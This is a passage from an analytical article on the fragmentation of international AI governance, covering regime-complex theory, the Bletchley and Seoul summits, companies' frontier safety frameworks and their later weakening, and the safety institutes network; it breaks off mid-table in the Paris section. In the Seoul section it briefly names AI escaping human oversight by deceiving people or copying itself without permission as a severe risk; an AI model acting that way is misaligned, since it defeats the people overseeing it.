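# Fragmentation of international AI governance: the AI summits, national frameworks and rival institutions

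## What fragmentation means and how to recognise it

International AI governance is the body of laws, treaties, declarations and standing institutions through which governments try to set common rules for artificial intelligence. The European Union has a binding law, the United States and China follow their own policies, and the United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue. A series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with another due in Geneva in June 2027. Political scientists call this fragmentation, meaning that several institutions or sets of rules cover the same subject with no authority above them. They use the term as a description, not as a criticism, and a fragmented field may work well or badly.

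The New Delhi summit shows how hard fragmentation can be to recognise from outside. On Friday 20 February, Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026; AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The next day, the United States and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration on AI cooperation (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called the American endorsement noteworthy because the United States had not endorsed the statement from the Paris summit a year before.

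The speech and the endorsement may both have been sincere, depending largely on what a government commits itself to when it endorses a text.

### The main forums and laws since 2019

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in its series, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The series is one of many strands of international AI governance, and most of the others are among the fifteen instruments that *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) gives the starting dates of the EU and Chinese laws. "Soft" describes anything that carries no legal obligation.

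| Year | Forum or law | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies | Soft |
| 2020 | Global Partnership on AI, founded mainly by advanced economies | Soft |
| 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the ethics of AI | Soft |
| 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process, with a code for AI developers | Soft |
| 2023 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Soft |
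| 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Soft |
| 2024 | Seoul summit | Soft |
| 2024 | Regional texts: the ASEAN guide and the African Union strategy | Soft |
| 2024 | EU AI Act, in force from 1 August | Binding in the EU |
| 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it |
| 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Soft |
| 2025 | Paris summit | Soft |
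| 2025 | BRICS statement on AI governance | Soft |
| 2025 | China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization, announced in July | Proposal |
| 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Soft |
| 2026 | China's amended Cybersecurity Law, with AI provisions, in effect from 1 January | Binding in China |
| 2026 | New Delhi summit | Soft |
| 2027 | Geneva summit, due in June | – |

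This list omits most of the field, since Guey and colleagues cite an inventory of more than a hundred institutions. But the number of forums is poor evidence of how many governments actively work in them. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the observation that there are many frameworks, but only a few states participate steadily in the most significant ones.

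### Signing, endorsing, taking note

A binding rule creates a legal duty, and whoever breaks it may have to answer to a court, a regulator or the other parties to a treaty. Declarations, codes and commitments that create no such duty are called soft law. A government that ignores a soft-law text breaks a promise at most, and the text is often too vague to count as a promise.

Treaties usually become binding in two steps. By signing, a state accepts the text as final and signals that it intends to join. Under the general law of treaties, signature alone obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. By ratifying, normally after a vote in parliament, it agrees to be bound by all the treaty's duties. A state can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The United States signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 but has never ratified it. Raustiala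 and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* attributes this partly to US objections to language on sharing profits with the countries where useful plants grow.

A government that endorses a declaration adds its name to a list, which is a political act with no fixed legal meaning. Journalists and analysts often write that countries "signed" such a text, as Daily Sabah and Brookings did for New Delhi, which blurs the difference between a declaration and a treaty. To "take note of" a text is weaker than endorsing it. The UN General Assembly recorded in 2001 that in its own resolutions the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

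The AI Impact Summit (2026) text, which 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed, sits near the bottom of this ladder. In this short text, the endorsers "take note of" initiatives six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. One of the stronger verbs comes at the end, where they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". The United States can therefore reject global governance and endorse the text without contradicting itself, because the text doesn't govern anyone.

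Soft law can still be useful, because governments can try out wording in a declaration before putting it in a treaty. In the 1980s, governments at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) dealt with the ownership of seeds and plant genes through a voluntary text, the International Undertaking. Raustiala and Victor found that governments adopted language on state ownership there while negotiators were still discussing the same language for the biodiversity convention. Whether this has happened with AI needs to be checked case by case.

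### Regime complexes and forum shopping

Scholars now call fields like this one "regime complexes", a term Raustiala and Victor introduced in 2004. In international relations, a regime is a set of agreed rules and procedures on one subject. A regime complex is "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that govern the same subject. The lack of hierarchy is important because, when treaties conflict, there is generally no equivalent of a national constitution to settle which rule wins.

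Their case is the ownership of plant genes, where the conflict is clear. For most of history anyone could take a seed or a plant cutting from anywhere, and nobody owned the genes inside. Biotechnology changed that from the 1970s. Companies wanted patents on the crops and drugs they developed, and poorer countries with diverse plant life wanted control of the raw material and a share of the profit. Five separate bodies of rules dealt with this, rather than a single negotiation: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the FAO, a network of crop research centres with gene banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (known as TRIPS), and the biodiversity convention. Different officials ran each. Agriculture ministries dominated the FAO, environment ministries controlled the biodiversity convention, and trade negotiators and patent lawyers concentrated on TRIPS.

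The last two had broadly the same member states, yet their rules partly undercut each other. TRIPS strengthened private property in improved plants, while the biodiversity convention obliged its parties to share the benefits. The same governments had agreed to both, but through different ministries in separate negotiations, which shows that overlapping membership does not guarantee consistent rules.

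The plant case also illustrates forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the institution most likely to produce the desired result. Developing countries held a majority in the FAO, which was open to every state, and in 1983 they obtained a declaration that plant genes, including improved varieties, were the common heritage of mankind. The United States instead took the issue to the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in exchange for stronger patent rules, and it got much of what it wanted.

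They also found that negotiators reached agreement most reliably when they faced a public deadline, such as the 1992 Rio conference, and that these agreements tended to be broad enough to hide the disputes. The TRIPS clause on plant varieties, for example, let states choose between patents and some other "effective" system, with a review after four years. A leaders' summit that ends with a declaration also sets a clear public deadline, so its texts are likely to be broad.

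In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a 2010 working paper published in a journal in 2011, Keohane and Victor described a range of ways to govern a problem internationally, from a single comprehensive treaty to a scatter of unconnected arrangements. A regime complex is a loosely linked set of arrangements somewhere in between. They gave three reasons why climate policy had settled in the middle. Different parts of the problem need different tools, a comprehensive treaty would require many governments to concede more than they seemed likely to gain, and people invested in existing institutions resist change. All three plausibly apply to AI. Keohane and Victor also argued that a well-designed complex can work better than any politically possible single regime, though others dispute this.

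### Three degrees of fragmentation

The parts of a regime complex can fit together well or badly. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) proposed a scale for judging this, based on how closely the institutions are tied to one another, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the important states back the same institutions.

In *synergistic* fragmentation, one core institution includes nearly every country and the others are closely tied to it. Biermann and colleagues give protection of the ozone layer as an example. States must separately ratify each of the several amendments to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, so membership differs between them, but one convention governs them all and no significant institution on the subject lies outside it. In *cooperative* fragmentation, institutions have weak links or an important state stays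 outside the core, but there is no open conflict. Biermann and colleagues put climate policy here because the United States belonged to the 1992 UN climate convention but rejected the Kyoto Protocol built on it. In *conflictive* fragmentation, which they illustrate with plant genetic resources, the institutions are hardly connected, their rules contradict each other, and rival groups of states accept or even promote the contradiction.

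One field can show all three degrees of fragmentation at once, as climate governance did. In 2005, for example, the United States and several partners started an Asia-Pacific partnership that dropped the UN climate convention's distinction between rich and poor countries. Almost no field is entirely free of fragmentation. Even the convention on the rights of the child, with 193 parties, lacked the United States and Somalia when Biermann and colleagues wrote. The existence of several AI forums is therefore not a meaningful finding without an assessment of how fragmented they are.

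AI governance also looks more fragmented the more broadly the subject is defined. A broad definition includes testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) for dangerous abilities, regulating hiring software, and providing cheap computing to poor countries. Institutions that deal with these separate matters may be doing different jobs rather than competing for the same one.

*Governance Fragmentation*, a later review by Biermann, van Driel and colleagues, found that synergistic cases are rather exceptional and that there is no generally agreed definition of fragmentation. It also reports that forest institutions agreed on vague norms such as sustainability but conflicted on concrete matters, such as what role civil society should have in achieving it. This is a reason to read summit declarations carefully, since comparing only the preambles will show agreement almost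 everywhere.

### Breadth and depth

An agreement's breadth is the number of states that join it, and its depth is how much it makes them change what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, measure depth against what states would have done without a treaty. A promise to continue existing policy therefore has zero depth, even if it is solemnly worded.

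They were answering scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their agreements and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have done damage, so she goes to concerts and counts the wrong notes. She is delighted that the orchestra with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes than the other, but she overlooks that it may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the treaty was easy to keep.

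Downs and colleagues supported this with a small model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if a country that cheats faces two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperation. Under the model's assumptions, even endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

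Deeper agreements also tend to have fewer members. Suppose there are ten states, of which the first will accept a burden of at most 1 unit, the second at most 2, and so on up to 10 for the tenth. A unit could be, for example, a million euros a year spent on inspecting AI companies. Every member must carry the same burden, and a state joins only if that burden is within its limit.

| Required burden per member | States that join | Total effort |
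|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

For any burden *b* from 1 to 10, the number of members is 11 − *b* and the total effort is *b* × (11 − *b*). The agreement with the most members and the most demanding agreement both achieve little or nothing. Total effort is highest when the burden is moderate and about half the states stay outside. An agreement with a record number of endorsements at a summit may therefore resemble the top row, with many members but little effect.

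The example assumes, however, that all members must adopt an identical policy. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a later article (1998) that agreements which start small tend to become deeper. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) found that the trade-off behind this claim appears only under that assumption. Many treaties don't require identical policies; the Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different emission limits for different countries. If each of the ten states above carried its own maximum, all ten would join and the total would be 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, far more than any uniform rule achieves. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that states disclose how much they could bear, and they have strong reasons to understate it. Still, a broad agreement need not be shallow if its drafters can vary the duties.

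Some members also matter more than others. Gilligan notes that the Montreal Protocol came into force with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. For rules on frontier AI, it matters far more whether the states that host the leading developers join than how many states join.

### Four questions for every case

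These ideas reduce to four questions that one can put to any summit, treaty or law.

1. **Who is in?** The number of members matters less than their share of the activity in question. It also matters who could join. Guey and colleagues distinguish bodies that admit states by shared values, by region or by capability from those open to all.

2. **What must they do?** The answer lies in the verbs, in who checks, and in what follows a breach. The measure is the distance from what the members would have done anyway.

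3. **Does it conflict with another rule?** Two rules conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. If one is merely stricter, a company can meet both by following the stricter one. Kurtz and Krawiecka assert that EU, American and Chinese rules contain irreconcilable conflicts for firms that operate in all three places. That is a strong claim, and it needs proof clause by clause, because three different approaches to regulation do not by themselves make it impossible to comply with all of them.

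4. **Did anyone act differently afterwards?** *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, separates the depth that governments write into an agreement from the depth visible in their behaviour, and the two can differ greatly.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer and the one that official accounts most often skip. Downs and colleagues give the example of the Mediterranean Plan against pollution. Its negotiators won consensus by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased. Even an improvement doesn't prove success, since it might have happened anyway. Judging it requires a baseline, and Downs and colleagues suggest two rough ones, either conditions on the day of signature or the trend of the preceding years carried forward. Both are unreliable for AI because companies revise their safety practices within months, for commercial as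 well as political reasons. A firm that publishes a safety policy after a summit may have had the draft ready beforehand.

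## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023–2024

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Both focused on frontier AI, and enough time has passed for researchers to check what governments and companies did about the promises made there.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They included both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

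The governments agreed to define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the definition changes as the technology improves. They expected harm to come from people misusing such models on purpose, or from developers failing to keep control of a model whose behaviour departed from what humans intended. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China thus accepted the same account of a risk that many researchers at the time considered speculative.

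The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not agree on what to do about AI's risks. Each country would build its own "risk-based policies", and the governments recognised that these might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. No government promised to license developers, to test models before release or to forbid anything. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure dangerous abilities. The declaration was very shallow as regulation, since every government could comply by carrying on as before.

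The summit did more for research. The governments agreed to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. In a ministerial statement, the British government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. It also announced a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

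Four major developers made a side agreement at Bletchley to open their models to government testers before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access.

### What governments agreed in Seoul

Governments adopted three texts in Seoul. Leaders agreed to a declaration and an annex on scientific cooperation, and the next day a larger group of ministers agreed to a separate statement. The Australian government reproduces all three in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

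| Text | Who agreed | Most specific content |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A shared account of frontier risk |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Plans to share information about models and build evaluations together |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Plans to identify thresholds for severe risk |

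China is on neither of the Seoul lists. Brazil and Ireland, which had agreed to the Bletchley text, are also missing from both, while Mexico and New Zealand are new to the longer one. The leaders' group was much smaller: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU.

The leaders' declaration supports "interoperability" between national rules, which means that companies could meet different countries' rules with the same tests, documents or standards. The annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, is more practical and lists steps that the countries might take together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating joint evaluations.

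The ministers at Seoul described the dangers more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They named two abilities that would make a model severely risky: giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which these risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

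The UK government announced in its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". That overstates what the ministers wrote. They planned to identify thresholds and hoped to have proposals to consider, but they did not commit to adopting any. In December 2025, companies were still setting their own thresholds in different ways.

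### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

As the Seoul summit opened, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the summit's most demanding text. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

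The companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. A safety framework is a company's written policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full the eight numbered paragraphs of commitments, and most of these paragraphs leave the companies some discretion.

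| Paragraph | What the company promises | What it still decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks across a model's life, including before release | Whether to assess before and during training, and whether to consider outside evaluations ("as appropriate") |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, and check how close its models are | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including how it will protect unreleased models from theft | Which protections it uses |
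| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all | Whether its protections have brought the risk back down |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | What counts as sufficient |
| VII | To be publicly transparent about how it carries out the commitments | What to withhold because publication would add to risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
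| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models and its framework | Whether outsiders take part ("if at all") |

The companies also affirmed existing good practices. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and tools that let people recognise AI-generated images and sound.

The commitments depend on the thresholds in paragraph II. A risk threshold is the point beyond which a company considers a danger unacceptable unless it adds protection. In older industries, regulators can often express this limit as a number. An aviation authority, for example, might accept no more than one fatal crash in ten million flights. Such numbers are hard to estimate for AI because it has a short history and no record of catastrophes. Most companies therefore use capability thresholds as a stand-in, describing what a model must not be able to do without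 extra safeguards.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies and quotes many examples from them. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests each new model for this ability. If the model is close to the threshold, the company must add stronger protections against theft and misuse, and if those protections aren't good enough, the policy requires it to stop.

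That last promise goes further than anything governments accepted at either summit. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result, and the commitments create no outside body that could overrule it.

### Which companies published a framework

The deadline was the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined the original sixteen: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. MLex (2025) reported the Chinese additions three days before the summit, when the UK government updated its list.

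Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese companies. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* appeared in July 2026.

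All the companies signed the same text. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, but only three of the nine from elsewhere did.

Some of the twelve companies would have published their policies anyway. The first such policy dates from September 2023, before either summit, and METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three. Nine more companies followed, several close to the deadline. xAI's first draft is dated the opening day of the Paris summit. The main legal duties took effect later, the EU's obligations for general-purpose models in August 2025 and California's frontier AI law in January 2026. Companies could see those laws coming, so the summit was not their only reason to publish. Still, the timing makes it likely that some of the documents would have appeared later, or not at all, without the Seoul deadline.

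### What the frameworks contain

METR's comparison from December 2025 makes it possible to check the twelve published frameworks against the paragraphs that the companies had signed.

| Element | Related paragraph | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | II | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security against theft of the model | III | 11 of 12 | Naver |
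| Safeguards at release | III | 12 of 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting release | IV | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | IV | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Accountability measures | VI | 12 of 12 | None |

The commitments let companies define thresholds by measures other than capability, such as estimates of risk, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily breach them. Cohere's framework still falls far short of what the company signed. It sets no conditions for halting development or release, and it deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, whereas the commitments concern severe risks from frontier models.

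A single vague sentence may be enough for a framework to count as having an element. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a much stricter test, scoring the same twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much better frameworks were possible using existing practices alone.

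Their most important finding for the Seoul commitments is that no company scored above 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. The companies had agreed in Seoul that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but such wording often makes this impossible.

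Several criteria go beyond the Seoul text, which doesn't require, for example, an executive in charge of risk or an internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also graded documents, not conduct, so a careful company would score lower than a careless one with a better document. The low totals therefore don't mean that companies broke four-fifths of their promises.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used a different method. It gave evidence collected up to June 2026 to a panel of seven experts, who graded nine companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D, while Mistral failed. Z.ai received a D− without having published a framework, which the institute attributes largely to China's regulatory environment. The grades depend on the judgement of a few people with no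 fixed weighting, but the top and bottom of the ranking match the evidence from the documents.

### How the frameworks have changed

In Seoul, the companies reserved the right to change their approach but promised to "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Zhu (2026) tested this promise in *Silent Revision*. He collected every public version he could find of the twelve frameworks and traced twelve revisions by seven companies. For each commitment in an older version, he looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. He then checked whether the company had disclosed the change in its own account of the revision.

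Of the 306 changes companies made to existing commitments, 230, or three-quarters, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments to their frameworks. If these count as changes too, the 230 make up just under half of the total.

The companies often failed to point these changes out. Zhu's strict measure counts a change as silent unless the company's account identified both the commitment and the direction in which it moved. By that measure, 64 per cent of the changes were silent. On a lenient measure, which accepts a mention of the general topic, 30 per cent were. xAI revised its framework four times and published no account of the changes, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul.

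Zhu relied heavily on AI models to classify the changes, and no second person independently repeated the work. The models disagreed most about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, and agreed much more on whether a commitment had become weaker. The finding about whether commitments weakened is therefore more reliable than the exact share of unannounced changes.

Companies have weakened some of the promises that mattered most in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous level. All four are among the eight companies that METR's table lists as having conditions for halting development, so that row now makes their commitments look stronger than they are in the current documents.

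Anthropic's change is the clearest. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the company would pause training if a model's abilities advanced faster than its security. Under version 3.0, it will delay development as needed if it has a significant lead over its competitors, and only while it believes the lead lasts. The company said the whole industry needs to address some of these risks together. This argument is serious, because one company's pause may achieve little if the others carry on. But paragraph IV has no exception for competition, and sixteen companies signed it at the same time, which was meant to ease this worry.

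A company can loosen its rules without breaking the Seoul commitments. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level. It will now release one if it has strong evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, which is close to what paragraph IV of the commitments requires.

Even an unchanged promise can be hard to enforce. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter modelrepublic, reports that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Whether that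 answer satisfies the framework is open to interpretation, and no independent body can settle such a question before a release.

By late 2026, the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify material changes within thirty days, and signatories to the EU's code of practice must send theirs to the regulator. Defenders of soft law hope that voluntary commitments will become law in this way. Neither rule requires a company to list every commitment it has changed, so a company can comply without pointing out the clauses it has weakened.

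### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's "State of the Science" project became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. He and his colleagues published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, cites the frameworks that Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Naver promised in Seoul, so these company documents are now part of the evidence that governments receive.

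The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. This reversed its position in Seoul, where it and ten other parties had affirmed their intention to promote common scientific understanding "through assessments such as the International AI Safety Report". Backing the report would have constrained the United States little, because the report recommends no policy and is not binding.

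The report was supposed to give governments an agreed set of facts, so that they could argue about policy without also arguing about whether the risks exist. After the decision, negotiators can no longer assume that the country with most of the leading developers accepts those facts. The scientists still published, and the decision doesn't weaken their evidence.

### The network of institutes

The leaders' annex from Seoul led to a working organisation within six months. On 21 November 2024, government institutes and offices met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not been part of the leaders' group in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had agreed to the annex but were not founding members.

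The members' institutes differed in form. In France, for example, a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory shared the work. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a study by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that each country could largely decide its institute's purpose.

Member institutes have tested several models together. They run the same tasks on the same model and compare results, which helps them see whether differences come from the model or from the testers. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024 and by July 2025 had moved on to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

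In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) noted that other bodies had already dropped "safety" from their names, including Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government presented the new name as a sign of the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the membership stayed the same.

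The United States stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting through its own renamed institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although it refused to back the safety report two months later. NIST (2026), the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, wrote that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for high-quality measurement. American officials evidently find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on how dangerous models are, so the name change may have been a worthwhile concession for the network.

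The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for independent evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they choose a test, record the settings under which the model ran, adjust their methods until they see the best the model can do, and keep proper logs.

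Agreed testing methods matter for any future rule because they would make conflicting results less likely. A model can score much better if testers give it more attempts or better tools, so two institutes may reach opposite conclusions about whether it has crossed the same threshold. The European Commission is a member of the network and also helps enforce the EU's AI law, so the network's methods could become part of binding rules.

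The guidance is still much narrower than what the leaders discussed in 2024. It does not cover monitoring safety incidents or sharing information about models, both of which were on the leaders' list. It also took twenty months to produce, and the models it concerns changed several times in that period. The members plan to work on evaluating agents next.

### The small guest list

Most governments took no part in the summits or the international network of AI safety institutes. The 28 countries at Bletchley were about one in seven of the UN's members, and the network has ten members, counting the EU. Critics argue that the organisers reached agreement by leaving most of the world out. Defenders reply that a small group could do technical work that a conference of nearly two hundred states could not.

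The criticism is only partly right about the Bletchley Declaration. The countries that endorsed it included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, so they were not a club of like-minded states. The declaration also committed governments to so little that most others could probably have accepted it, as many later accepted the equally undemanding New Delhi declaration.

The guest list probably had more influence on the summit's subject. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments expressed support for development and for narrowing the digital divide, but both items on their agenda concerned frontier risk. Governments that mainly wanted cheaper computing power or trained staff would be unlikely to have chosen that agenda. The organisers of the Paris summit soon widened the theme.

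The case for limited membership is stronger for the network of AI safety institutes. Joint testing requires specialist staff and access to models, and some of the results could help an attacker. The leaders in Seoul recognised this when they included research security among their aims. Members would probably share less if any government could join. The network's output is modest so far, but the institutes have tested models together and agreed on methods, which is more concrete than anything the Bletchley or Seoul declaration led governments to do together.

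China's absence matters most. Its government accepted the Bletchley text but joined neither of the Seoul texts and is not in the network. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the commitments has published a framework, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek signed. Inviting China to join the network might not have solved this, since it might have declined, and other members might have held back information if it had accepted. The institutes can still test the many Chinese models that anyone can download, but only after release, when it is too late to ask the developer to delay it.

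## The Paris summit, 2025

France hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it. The organisers called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Bletchley had been the AI Safety Summit. China, India and most of Europe signed the closing statement. The United States and Britain did not sign it, although they had backed the texts of both earlier summits.

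### A wider agenda

France brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its Bletchley summit at 100 people from 30 countries. The programme was broader too. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the main themes as innovation and investment, culture, the environment, and access to AI for everyone, including people in poorer countries. Severe risks from frontier models, which had dominated Bletchley, were a minor topic in Paris.

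France had commercial reasons for the change. Macron wanted to present his country as Europe's leader in AI, and a summit about opportunity attracts investors more easily than one about catastrophic risks. He said that French nuclear plants could power the new data centres ("plug baby, plug!") and announced investment pledges of €109 billion. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, which gave European leaders another reason to promote European AI companies.

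There was also a good argument for a wider agenda. Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory and little influence over how one tests its models, but all of them have to deal with AI in workplaces, schools and power grids. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) introduced the event with health, education and labour. A preparatory group on governance, with 29 states as well as companies and civil society organisations, met for seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's Indian and French chairs, Singh and Verdier, says the group looked for points of consensus and tried to map what AI governance needs, from technical standards to ethics guidelines.

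### What the signatories promised

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full. It has six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical and safe; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. The more specific passages require very little of the governments that signed.

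| Subject | What the signatories wrote | What a government had to do |
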